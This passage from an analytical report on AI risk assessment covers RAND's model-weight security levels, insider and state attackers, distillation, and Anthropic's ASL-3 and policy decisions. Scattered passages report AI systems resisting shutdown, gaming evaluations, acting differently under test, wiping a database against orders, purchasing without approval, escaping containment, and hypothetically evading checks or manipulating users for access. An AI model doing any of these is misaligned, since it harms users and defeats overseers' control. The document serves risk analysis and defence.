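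The missing estimate matters again once a safeguard becomes expensive, because the company can't decide whether it is worth the money without some idea of how often the agent would go wrong. Stix and colleagues tell assessors to weigh the benefits of reducing human oversight against the risks. Suppose the engineers' approvals cost $300,000 a year, and one wrongly cancelled repair could cost $40 million. If the engineers would catch every such mistake, requiring their approval is worth the cost only when the yearly chance of such a mistake is above 0.75%. If they would miss half of the mistakes, the threshold rises to 1.5%.

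There is also no rule for choosing between deployments. A company with 20 high-stakes systems and enough staff to review five would have to decide for itself how to rank them.

### Asset, weakness and attacker

The repair agent could fill three roles at once. It becomes an asset when engineers stop keeping their own schedule and rely on it. It is a weakness if an outsider can hijack it by hiding instructions in a supplier's parts list. It would be an attacker if its training left it with aims the company does not share.

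Advice that suits one role can be wrong for another. If the agent is an important asset, an assessor would normally recommend a spare, perhaps a second copy that takes over automatically if the first stops. But if the agent is the danger, the copy probably has the same fault, and the automatic takeover makes the agent harder to shut down. A manual schedule that engineers practise using would help in all three cases. The Federation of American Scientists recommends tested fallback procedures of this kind, and warns that people who rely on automation may lose the skill to work without it.

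More broadly, it recommends treating a model's goals, monitoring, access and shutdown procedures as parts of one security boundary, much as a company guards against threats from its own employees. This is sensible advice about what to protect, but it leaves open how to include the model in the formula.

Restricting permissions avoids part of the problem, because an agent with no access to the pump controls cannot use them to cut off the water, whether by mistake, deliberately or because it has been hijacked. But the agent's permissions do not restrict an outsider who steals the model or tampers with it, so the company still needs a conventional security assessment.

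### What counts as intention

If a threat requires both intent and capability, an analyst has to decide what intent means for a model. An analyst who believes software cannot intend anything would rate the threat as zero, however capable the system. Another who counts all goal-directed behaviour as intent would have to say that a chess program has it.

The Federation of American Scientists leaves the question open. It describes the theory of convergent instrumental goals, which holds that systems with very different objectives may adopt similar intermediate steps because those steps help with many objectives. In controlled tests, some models with broad goals have interfered with the conditions of an evaluation or resisted shutdown. Critics object that many of these tests used artificial settings or prompts that encouraged the behaviour. They add that showing a model can behave this way under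 particular conditions does not show that it is likely to do so unprompted in real use.

The critics' distinction suggests replacing intent with how often a system takes harmful actions in a given setting. This avoids the question of what goals a model has. But this rate is still hard to measure if models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Stix and colleagues treat misalignment (a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and malfunction as alternative triggers for the same loss of control. They cite a coding agent that wiped a company's live database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. In another case, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find the cheapest option, but it made a purchase without seeking the confirmation OpenAI had trained it to request. Tighter permissions could have prevented both incidents, whatever caused them.

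The distinction between a fault and an adaptive adversary still matters when a company decides how much to rely on its safeguards. Suppose two independent checks each miss 10% of harmful actions. Accidents would get past both only 1% of the time. But a system trying to avoid the checks could look for an action that both miss and, once it found one, use it every time, making the checks far less effective. The playbook advises assessors to allow for one form of this, in which future systems manipulate users into giving them more access.

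### Copies that nobody can recall

A company whose agent wipes a database may be able to restore a backup, but it has no comparable remedy for a model that has escaped, whether a thief copied the weights or the model copied itself onto other computers. Permissions no longer help, because the owner can enforce them only on systems it controls.

The Federation of American Scientists compares an escaped AI with things that have already spread out of control. NotPetya, malware that copied itself between networks, did an estimated $10 billion or more of damage, and Covid-19 cost the world economy over $10 trillion. Neither could plan, so an AI that can plan might do far more harm. The federation recommends research into containment, emergency shutdown and rollback, which would mostly help before a copy of the AI escapes. If one does, it mainly recommends resilience, meaning that hospitals, utilities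 and governments prepare to withstand attacks they could not prevent.

The formula captures a lasting loss only if the analyst counts all of it. Suppose a cyberattack would cost $300 million once, while an escaped copy would cost $100 million a year for five years, or $500 million in total. If both are equally likely, the escaped copy is the larger risk, but an analyst who counted only the first year's damage would rank it well below the cyberattack.

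Stix and colleagues try to capture this by scoring scenarios for severity and for persistence, or how hard the harm is to stop. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios involving loss of control, and judged 12 concrete enough to estimate the damage in dollars. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Four of the 12 scenarios ended in human extinction, which they call strict loss of control. The other eight were "bounded", meaning that people could eventually contain the damage, perhaps at great cost. They class events below about $1.4 billion as "deviation", using a threshold adapted from an American assessment of national risks. The lost database and the unapproved purchase are both deviations.

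The paper rightly asks about persistence, but it uses the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity. Each scenario's two scores are therefore equal, and the method cannot distinguish a $50 billion accident that ends in a day from $50 billion of damage by copies of an AI system that nobody can find. The paper accepts that cost is an imperfect measure and invites others to improve on it.

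### Terms that rise together

A more capable model can make attackers more effective, lead institutions to hand over more control and make failures spread faster. The Federation of American Scientists therefore expects AI to affect all three terms of the formula at once. It cites Cox's warning about correlated terms and says the formula is better understood as a rule of thumb than as a literal equation.

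An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose that slow and fast progress in AI are equally likely over the next year.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempted attack | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that it succeeds | 20% | 40% |
| Loss if it succeeds | $100 million | $200 million |
| Expected loss | $2 million | $16 million |

The expected loss is the average of $2 million and $16 million, which is $9 million. An analyst who averaged each row first would multiply 15% by 30% by $150 million and get $6.75 million, which is 25% too low.

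Multiplying the averages can also give too high a figure. The federation notes that the capabilities that help attackers find software flaws also help defenders find them. If fast progress cut an attack's chance of success to 10%, the correct figure would be $3 million, but multiplying the averages would give about $3.4 million.

The remedy is to calculate the risk separately for each possible future and average the results. The federation's three views of AI could serve as those futures, but somebody would have to estimate how likely each one is and the values of the formula's terms in each.

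Stix and colleagues don't use the multiplication, but they find the same link between capability and risk. They expect economic and strategic pressure to put more capable systems into more important jobs, with wider permissions. Restricting permissions would then mean giving up more, just as it became more necessary. Unless governments and companies manage this carefully, they think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough access and ability that a single malfunction or misaligned goal could cause a loss of control. The water company may find it easy to deny a mediocre agent access to its pumps, but harder to refuse a better agent that could save it millions by running them.

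### Harms that nobody has listed

These calculations cover only harms that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has imagined, and proposes a routine for identifying catastrophes in the last group. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often it would happen and what it would cost. The organisers add the result to a running estimate of total risk, publish it and start again with a new story.

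American terrorism insurance is a partial precedent. The government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a specific street corner in Atlanta, and specified the amount of radioactive caesium, the time of day and the wind direction. In a hypothetical version for AI, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 passengers.

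Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to limit exaggeration, since the underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability. The stories can also show where to intervene, which may be more useful for budgeting than the probability. In the subway case, the authorities might watch for suspicious requests to the model, then check laboratories for the ingredients.

The mathematical case for the method is simple. An imagined attack that would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $2 billion adds $2 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who does no systematic speculation might notice only a quarter of such risks, and would then leave out an average of $1.5 million a year for each one. But the model measures this shortfall against the underwriters' own estimate, so it shows only that people who consider fewer catastrophes will expect smaller losses, which is true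 even if the underwriters' figures are far too high.

The insurance precedent also gives AI planners the least help with estimating probability, where they need it most. The Atlanta exercise called for an estimate of the bombing's losses but not of its likelihood. Specifying an exact corner and time makes the loss easier to estimate, but the probability of a bombing at that place and time is close to zero. Underwriters would have to judge the probability of a whole class of similar attacks, without double-counting attacks that appear in several scenarios.

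The writers would fail to imagine some harms, however many stories they produced. *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that a misaligned AI might even favour these harms, because its overseers have not prepared to detect them. It suggests keeping some scenarios secret from such systems, though this would make the scenarios harder to share with the people who need them.

Least privilege, the old security principle that Stix and colleagues apply to permissions, offers some protection without a list of possible harms. If the water company denies its agent email because the job does not require it, the company blocks every harm the agent could do by email, including those nobody has described. The company still has to consider what could go wrong with the access the agent does need, and it can miss something.

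## Stolen model weights: RAND's security levels

A developer that restricts what its model may do still has to stop thieves from copying the weights, and it usually doesn't know who might try. To deal with this uncertainty, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), sorts possible attackers by their resources, judges which methods of theft each kind could carry out, and works out what security would stop them. In terms of the risk formula, RAND estimated vulnerability separately for each kind of attacker and left the model's owner to judge the threat (whether an attack would come) and the consequence.

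RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at leading AI companies. It focused on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, which makes a theft easier to notice, and most people who work with them never need to read them in full. By contrast, an engineer could memorise the model's architecture, or basic structure.

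### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class by its "operational capacity", meaning the people, time, money and existing access that an operation can draw on.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
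| 3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

Insiders are hard to place on this scale because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but may already have access to the weights. RAND grouped the two together because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures needed only partly overlap.

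The classes still depend partly on intent, because a state agency belongs in class 4 or class 5 according to how badly it wants the weights. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A developer worried about such a state therefore has to guess whether its weights would be a top-priority target.

Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3 can probably stop attackers in class 3 and below. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as security that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

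### From feasibility scores to an order of work

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. They range from tricking an employee into giving up a password to a military takeover of the building, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them. Experts then helped RAND score how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. The scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points.

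The imagined victim is an ordinary technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain, so the scores are not the odds of losing the model. The scores also reflect a thief's reluctance to use a costly or risky method, which is presumably part of why an armed break-in scores only 2 for a standard state operation but 4 for a top-priority one.

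To turn the scores into an order of work, RAND placed each measure against a vector in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. The table gives some of RAND's scores, and the last column applies this rule to them. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a side-channel attack reads secrets from signals that a machine gives off as it works.

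| Attack vector | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Protection starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Direct access to many zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
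| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Side-channel attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Of the 38 vectors, the rule adds 10 at SL1, 5 at SL2, 14 at SL3, 8 at SL4 and 1 at SL5, so SL3 adds the most new kinds of attack. By this count, nine vectors are feasible only for states, although RAND's text gives the number as eight. SL4 and SL5 add fewer vectors, but a company also has to defend much better against the earlier ones, because states are better at those too.

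RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before spending heavily on the next, since costs rise steeply. At SL1 a company turns on multifactor authentication and keeps its software up to date. At SL2 it stores the weights only on servers, tracks every copy and pays outsiders to test its defences. At SL3 it lets fewer people access the weights, makes them work through software that makes copying difficult, and sets up a programme to detect insider threats. SL4 moves the most important protections from software into hardware. SL5 requires storing weights on a completely isolated network, and RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve that level.

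SL4's hardware protections include a limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte a second. A thief who had defeated every other protection would still need 23 days to copy them, during which someone might notice the theft. The same limit would still allow well over 100,000 words of ordinary text a second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

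In its press release, RAND (2024) also listed seven measures for companies to prioritise immediately, including centralising the copies of the weights, reducing the number of people with access and hiring outside red teams. None was widely used, although RAND thought all seven were feasible within a year. One of them, confidential computing, protects the weights even while a chip is using them. It belongs to SL4, so RAND's priorities did not strictly follow its security levels.

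### What the levels leave open

Grouping measures into packages addresses one of Cox's objections to scoring defences one at a time. RAND treats many of the attack vectors as separate routes to the weights, so better software security does not make up for an employee who takes bribes. But a company that can afford only half of a level's measures gets little help in choosing which half. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belonged in each level than about which ones contributed most to security.

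The experts also agreed much more about criminals than about states. Their views on the top levels ranged from a belief that SL3 would stop any attacker to a belief that no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should be able to access the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND describes its scores as a rough "center of mass" of opinion. The evidence is therefore weakest for the most expensive decisions, which are whether to go beyond SL3 and how far.

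The sorting rule also does not account for how often attackers try. A vector with a 10% chance of success scores 1, so a company planning against that class of attacker can put off defending against it. Yet ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, but its levels do not depend on the number of attempts. A company with many enemies may need a higher level than one with few, even if all the enemies are equally skilled.

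The 2024 scores may also be out of date. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concluded that AI had removed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored groups and individual hackers. If a lone professional could now do everything that RAND expected of a syndicate, 14 vectors would move from SL3 to SL2. The real change is probably smaller, because AI helps more with finding software flaws than with bribing an employee. Still, a company using the 2024 table might plan against the right kind of attacker but underestimate what that attacker can do.

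RAND leaves the owner of the weights to choose which class of attacker to plan against, and that choice depends on how likely an attack is, which is uncertain. Suppose that stolen weights would lead to $5 billion of harm, and that moving from SL3 to SL4 would cut a state's chance of stealing them from 80% to 30% per attempt. The move would prevent an expected $2.5 billion of harm per attempt. If it cost $200 million a year, it would be worth buying when the chance of an attempt was above 8% a year. The owner does not need to know the exact chance, but it has to judge whether the chance is above or below 8%.

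### New standards for SL3 and SL5

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) makes the third level more specific by setting out 262 security controls against organised crime and insiders, adapted from a widely used American government catalogue. The controls cover 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, compared with the 29 that score above 1 for class 3 in the 2024 table. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

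The work needed for SL5 takes far longer. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) therefore prioritise the measures that companies must plan years ahead. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding they need it. Their first draft, from March 2026, focuses on buildings, hardware and the ability to vet and manage trusted staff.

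Suppose a secure data centre takes three years to build and new access rules take six months to introduce. If a company might need both in three years, starting the data centre a year late delays the whole plan by a year, whereas the access rules can wait two and a half years without delaying it. The access rules might reduce more risk per dollar today, but the data centre has to start first. RAND made a similar exception in 2024, when it advised companies that needed several levels quickly to begin the slowest parts of the higher levels early.

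SL5 requires AI chips that can protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and that manufacturers' security plans don't cover physical attacks. Chip security features take years to develop, so an AI developer that waits until it needs them will be too late to influence the design.

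The draft calls for a network with no outside connections. The network would keep the weights of the most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building and with a physical limit on how much data can get out. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data on encrypted storage devices. These restrictions might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which would be a serious drawback for a company whose computing power is spread around the country.

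Thiergart and colleagues admit that they do not know whether long-distance links can be made safe enough to relax this rule, or whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help. A company that starts early could therefore spend a great deal on a building designed to the wrong requirements. If a few months of research could settle one of these questions, it would be sensible to do that research before construction, but some may stay open for years.

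The draft also treats a misaligned model that might copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat. It argues that defences against states would help here too, and leaves measures specific to such models for a later version. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a faulty test setup let them reach the internet. In Anthropic's account, the models did not steal any weights, but they did get through a boundary meant to contain them.

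### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Even perfect protection for the weights would leave other valuable secrets exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method to the techniques and know-how that developers use to improve their models. It identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five more security levels, one for each class of attacker.

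Insights are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. An employee can give one away in a short conversation or by leaving it visible on a screen, and limiting how fast data can leave a server doesn't prevent that. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their work requires. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI already did some of this in 2025 by allowing staff working on the o1 model to discuss it only with colleagues who had access to the project.

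RAND's way of ordering the work is less useful for insights than for weights. For weights, bribery scores 1 for amateurs and 4 for syndicates, so protection against it can wait until SL3. For insights, the study's participants rated human sources and careless staff as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, so the classes do not help a company decide how soon to guard against each route.

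Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. This makes sense against a criminal gang, which could run stolen weights but could not afford to train a leading model from stolen insights. It makes less sense against a state with plenty of chips and engineers. However, strict secrecy will probably slow research, because researchers cannot discuss their work or travel freely.

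### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. Its sources were two people familiar with the matter, according to the Greek news site Protothema. Reuters could not independently confirm the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

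Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). According to the same article, Anthropic acknowledged in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. RAND includes insiders in class 3, so this admission is consistent with a rating slightly below SL3.

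A company rated slightly below SL3 might lack one of the 262 controls or fifty, and the missing ones might be trivial or might leave an easy route to the weights. Still, the rating suggests that progress has been slow. In May 2024 RAND thought companies could introduce its seven priority measures within a year. Two and a half years later, the two companies had apparently not quite reached SL3, the level meant to stop criminals and insiders. If RAND's estimate is right, a developer that began the remaining work when RAND published its SL3 standard could finish between February and August 2027.

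Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that defending against states needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required companies and governments to work together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies Protothema reported.

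The main drawback of stronger security is delay. Rosen said it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see, which could slow research. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had already put off training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and placed strict limits on the computers used for development, according to the Hebrew-language ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. A six-week delay would use up almost a quarter of a company's six-month lead over its closest competitors.

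A company that accepts such delays alone may fall behind its rivals, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A common requirement would remove much of the disadvantage of acting first among American companies, though it would not bind their foreign competitors. It would also stop a thief from choosing the least secure of several developers with similar models.

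### Other routes to the same capability

Critics of heavy spending on weight security can point out that a thief often has other ways to get a similar model. RAND accepts that guarding particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the developer has published them. Open-weight models from other developers have been following the leading closed models within months, so much of what a thief could steal today will soon be available free. The computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance has also fallen, halving about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, according to an estimate cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If that continued, a rival could match today's model with about a third of the computing power in a year and an eighth in two years.

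Rivals can also learn from a model through distillation, which means collecting large numbers of its outputs and training their own model to imitate them. Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million interactions with its Claude models between May and July 2026 to a campaign linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic believes the campaign was meant to improve Alibaba's Qwen models, and described it as the largest illicit distillation effort so far.

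An air-gapped store of weights would not have stopped this campaign, because it used the models' normal outputs. The relevant defences are monitoring and limits on how much each customer can use. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, the only misuse case in Anthropic's September report that involved its most powerful models was also a distillation campaign. In 2024, RAND gave distillation a score of only 2 for standard state operations but warned that the threat could change very rapidly. The number of interactions shows how hard somebody tried to copy Claude's ability but not how much of it they copied, whereas stealing the weights gives the thief all of it.

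These alternatives reduce the value of weight security by shortening the period in which a stolen model gives the thief something new. In the earlier example, an SL4 upgrade was worth buying if the chance of an attempted theft was above 8% a year. Suppose the $5 billion of harm would build up evenly over two years, after which anybody could download an equally capable model. If such a model appeared after six months instead, the theft would add only $1.25 billion of harm, and the break-even chance would rise to 32%.

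But harm may not build up evenly. Hospitals, banks and software companies are most exposed when an attacker first gets a new ability, before they have fixed the weaknesses it can exploit. If half of the $5 billion came in the first three months and the rest evenly after that, the theft would still cause almost $2.9 billion of harm in six months, and the break-even chance would be 14%. Most of a short lead's value may therefore come from giving defenders time to prepare, if they use it.

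Advocates of weight security also argue that a thief can run the model without the safeguards on the developer's own service. This is a good reason to fear theft more than ordinary use of the service, but it is weaker once an equally capable open-weight model exists, because people can use that model without safeguards too. The argument therefore depends largely on how far the stolen model is ahead of open-weight models, since theft lets somebody use its abilities unsupervised sooner than they otherwise could.

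The case for security is strongest for models a company has not released. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use, so theft may be the only way to copy it. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable models to be used increasingly for AI research inside the company, where they could help build their successors. A thief could use such a model to make further progress, and a few months' lead might then be worth much more than it is now.

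This suggests protecting the newest unreleased models most strictly and accepting weaker protection for older ones as open-weight models catch up with them. A secure building would still be useful after a model lost its lead, because the company could use it for the next one. The building's cost should therefore be weighed against the harm it would prevent over several generations of models, even if each stays ahead for only a few months.

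## Claude Opus 4: safeguards applied when a danger could not be ruled out

RAND's security levels match defences to kinds of thief, but a developer still has to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need them. Many developers test each new model against a capability threshold and add stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger safeguards, although it had not established that the model had reached the threshold.

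### Test, compare, then spend

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 added defences against sophisticated non-state attackers.

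The relevant threshold for Opus 4 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model crosses it if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Anthropic tested for this ability with substitute tasks, such as asking the model how to acquire a virus.

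In its announcement, Anthropic explained that the stronger safeguards become compulsory when a model reaches the threshold or when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. By this rule, the safeguards were arguably compulsory for Opus 4, though Anthropic described them as a precaution. The rule also means that an inconclusive test costs the developer money, which gives it a reason to improve its tests.

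Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold, but the model had improved somewhat on the biological tasks. The company decided to prepare ASL-3 for its next most advanced model, even if tests had not yet shown that the model needed it. It wanted the safeguards ready early and expected the first version to need fixing.

Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons tasks, including virus acquisition. Experts who probed it saw more worrying behaviour, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, improved only modestly and did not come close to the threshold. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 on Opus 4 but could not rule out ASL-3. It also noted that testing takes longer as models approach a threshold.

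Applying safeguards right away can cost less than delaying a release to find out whether they are necessary. Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million and there is an even chance that the model does not need them. Waiting for a conclusive test would save an expected $10 million. If the delay would cost the company more than that, it should install the safeguards and continue testing. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards from Opus 4 if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

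### What the safeguards covered

Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists about how an amateur might use a model to make a weapon. They described a long process that requires knowledge and skill, often fails, and usually has at least one step where people get stuck. A model would help most by answering questions over many sessions. Anthropic therefore focused on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards across many questions.

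The main new defence was a set of classifiers, AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered four kinds of weapon. Slower monitoring looked for harmful content the classifiers had missed, and a bounty programme paid outsiders who found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering one. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate research.

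Anthropic also said the measures did not aim to stop jailbreaks that worked only on particular questions, or to hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. This prioritisation depends on the specialists being right that an amateur needs sustained help, since somebody stuck on only one step might get enough from one successful jailbreak.

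To protect the weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. It limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, and required a second person to approve each request for access. Staff computers would run only approved software. About 5.2% of employees worked on security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5–10% range the standard anticipated.

The standard covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excluded states that specifically targeted Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic excluded these attackers on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That makes sense for a state with its own weapons scientists, though such a state could still pass the model's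 weights to somebody who lacks that expertise.

The reason does not apply to employees, some of whom Anthropic also excluded from the standard. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who had continuing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. These employees were the best placed to steal the model, and they could have sold it to anyone. The rule requiring a second person's approval would still have made such a theft harder.

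Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) dates this exclusion to 14 May 2025. Before then, the company had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement of the safeguards to 22 May, so Anthropic narrowed their scope eight days before announcing them. A company that writes the standard it has to meet can always narrow it in this way.

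### The policy since 2025

Ruling out a danger became harder as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said this judgment was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on judging whether a model had crossed the threshold.

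Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The old version had committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

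| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Show that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to create new types | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Hold off well-funded teams, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
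| AI systems with enough access and ability to commit irreversible sabotage | Report on their abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Show that they will not do so |
| Automating AI research, or dramatically speeding it up | Log and analyse all critical development work, research stronger security, test models for dangerous tendencies | Security near SL4, and controls that bind even the chief executive |

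For new types of weapon, Anthropic promises less than it believes is necessary across the industry, because it designed ASL-3 to protect against attackers without state backing. It says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, but has promised to try to follow them where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice. This is reasonable, but the earlier commitment lasted only until it became inconvenient, and other companies can likewise say that they cannot commit unless Anthropic does.

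The threshold for automated research soon led to another decision under uncertainty. A company can meet it if the pace of progress doubles and AI is probably responsible for much of the increase. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and better methods together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, so a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain, as much as two normal years. In August 2026, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold.

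METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unpublished version of Anthropic's analysis. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low but said they had plausibly crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. The estimate was so close to two that a small change in the method could have changed the answer.

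On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it applies when the company observes "or expects" a doubling. As Zinner points out, a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research has taken place. But outsiders can't check an expectation as easily as a test result, and Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much it expected progress to speed up.

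Later that month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. If a new generation otherwise took four months and no other work could proceed during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50–75%. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

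### Why developers use capability thresholds

A developer can test its own model but may never learn who wants to misuse it. Anthropic could decide how to protect Opus 4 without first estimating how many people wanted to build a biological weapon. The GAO had a similar reason for assessing criticality separately in 2001, when officials knew they might have missed a threat.

Thresholds also make companies start work before they need the result, which Anthropic regards as one of the successes of its policy. For example, to limit the flow of data out of secure systems, its engineers had to find out where data was going, which helped them detect intrusions. A published threshold may also help staff resist pressure to release a model without safeguards, although the company can still rewrite the policy.

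Anthropic does have to consider the attackers when it chooses safeguards. It could decide to concentrate on universal jailbreaks only after imagining an amateur who needed months of help. It said it would keep reviewing how many potential attackers there were and how long they would need access to the model.

### Capability, baselines and unnamed attackers

The same ability can be much more dangerous in one year than in another. A model that finds software flaws does less damage if companies repair them quickly, and more if a criminal group has learned how to use the model. Neither change would affect the model's test score. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that many companies' thresholds rely solely on capability tests or narrow scenarios and are only weakly linked to evidence of actual harm.

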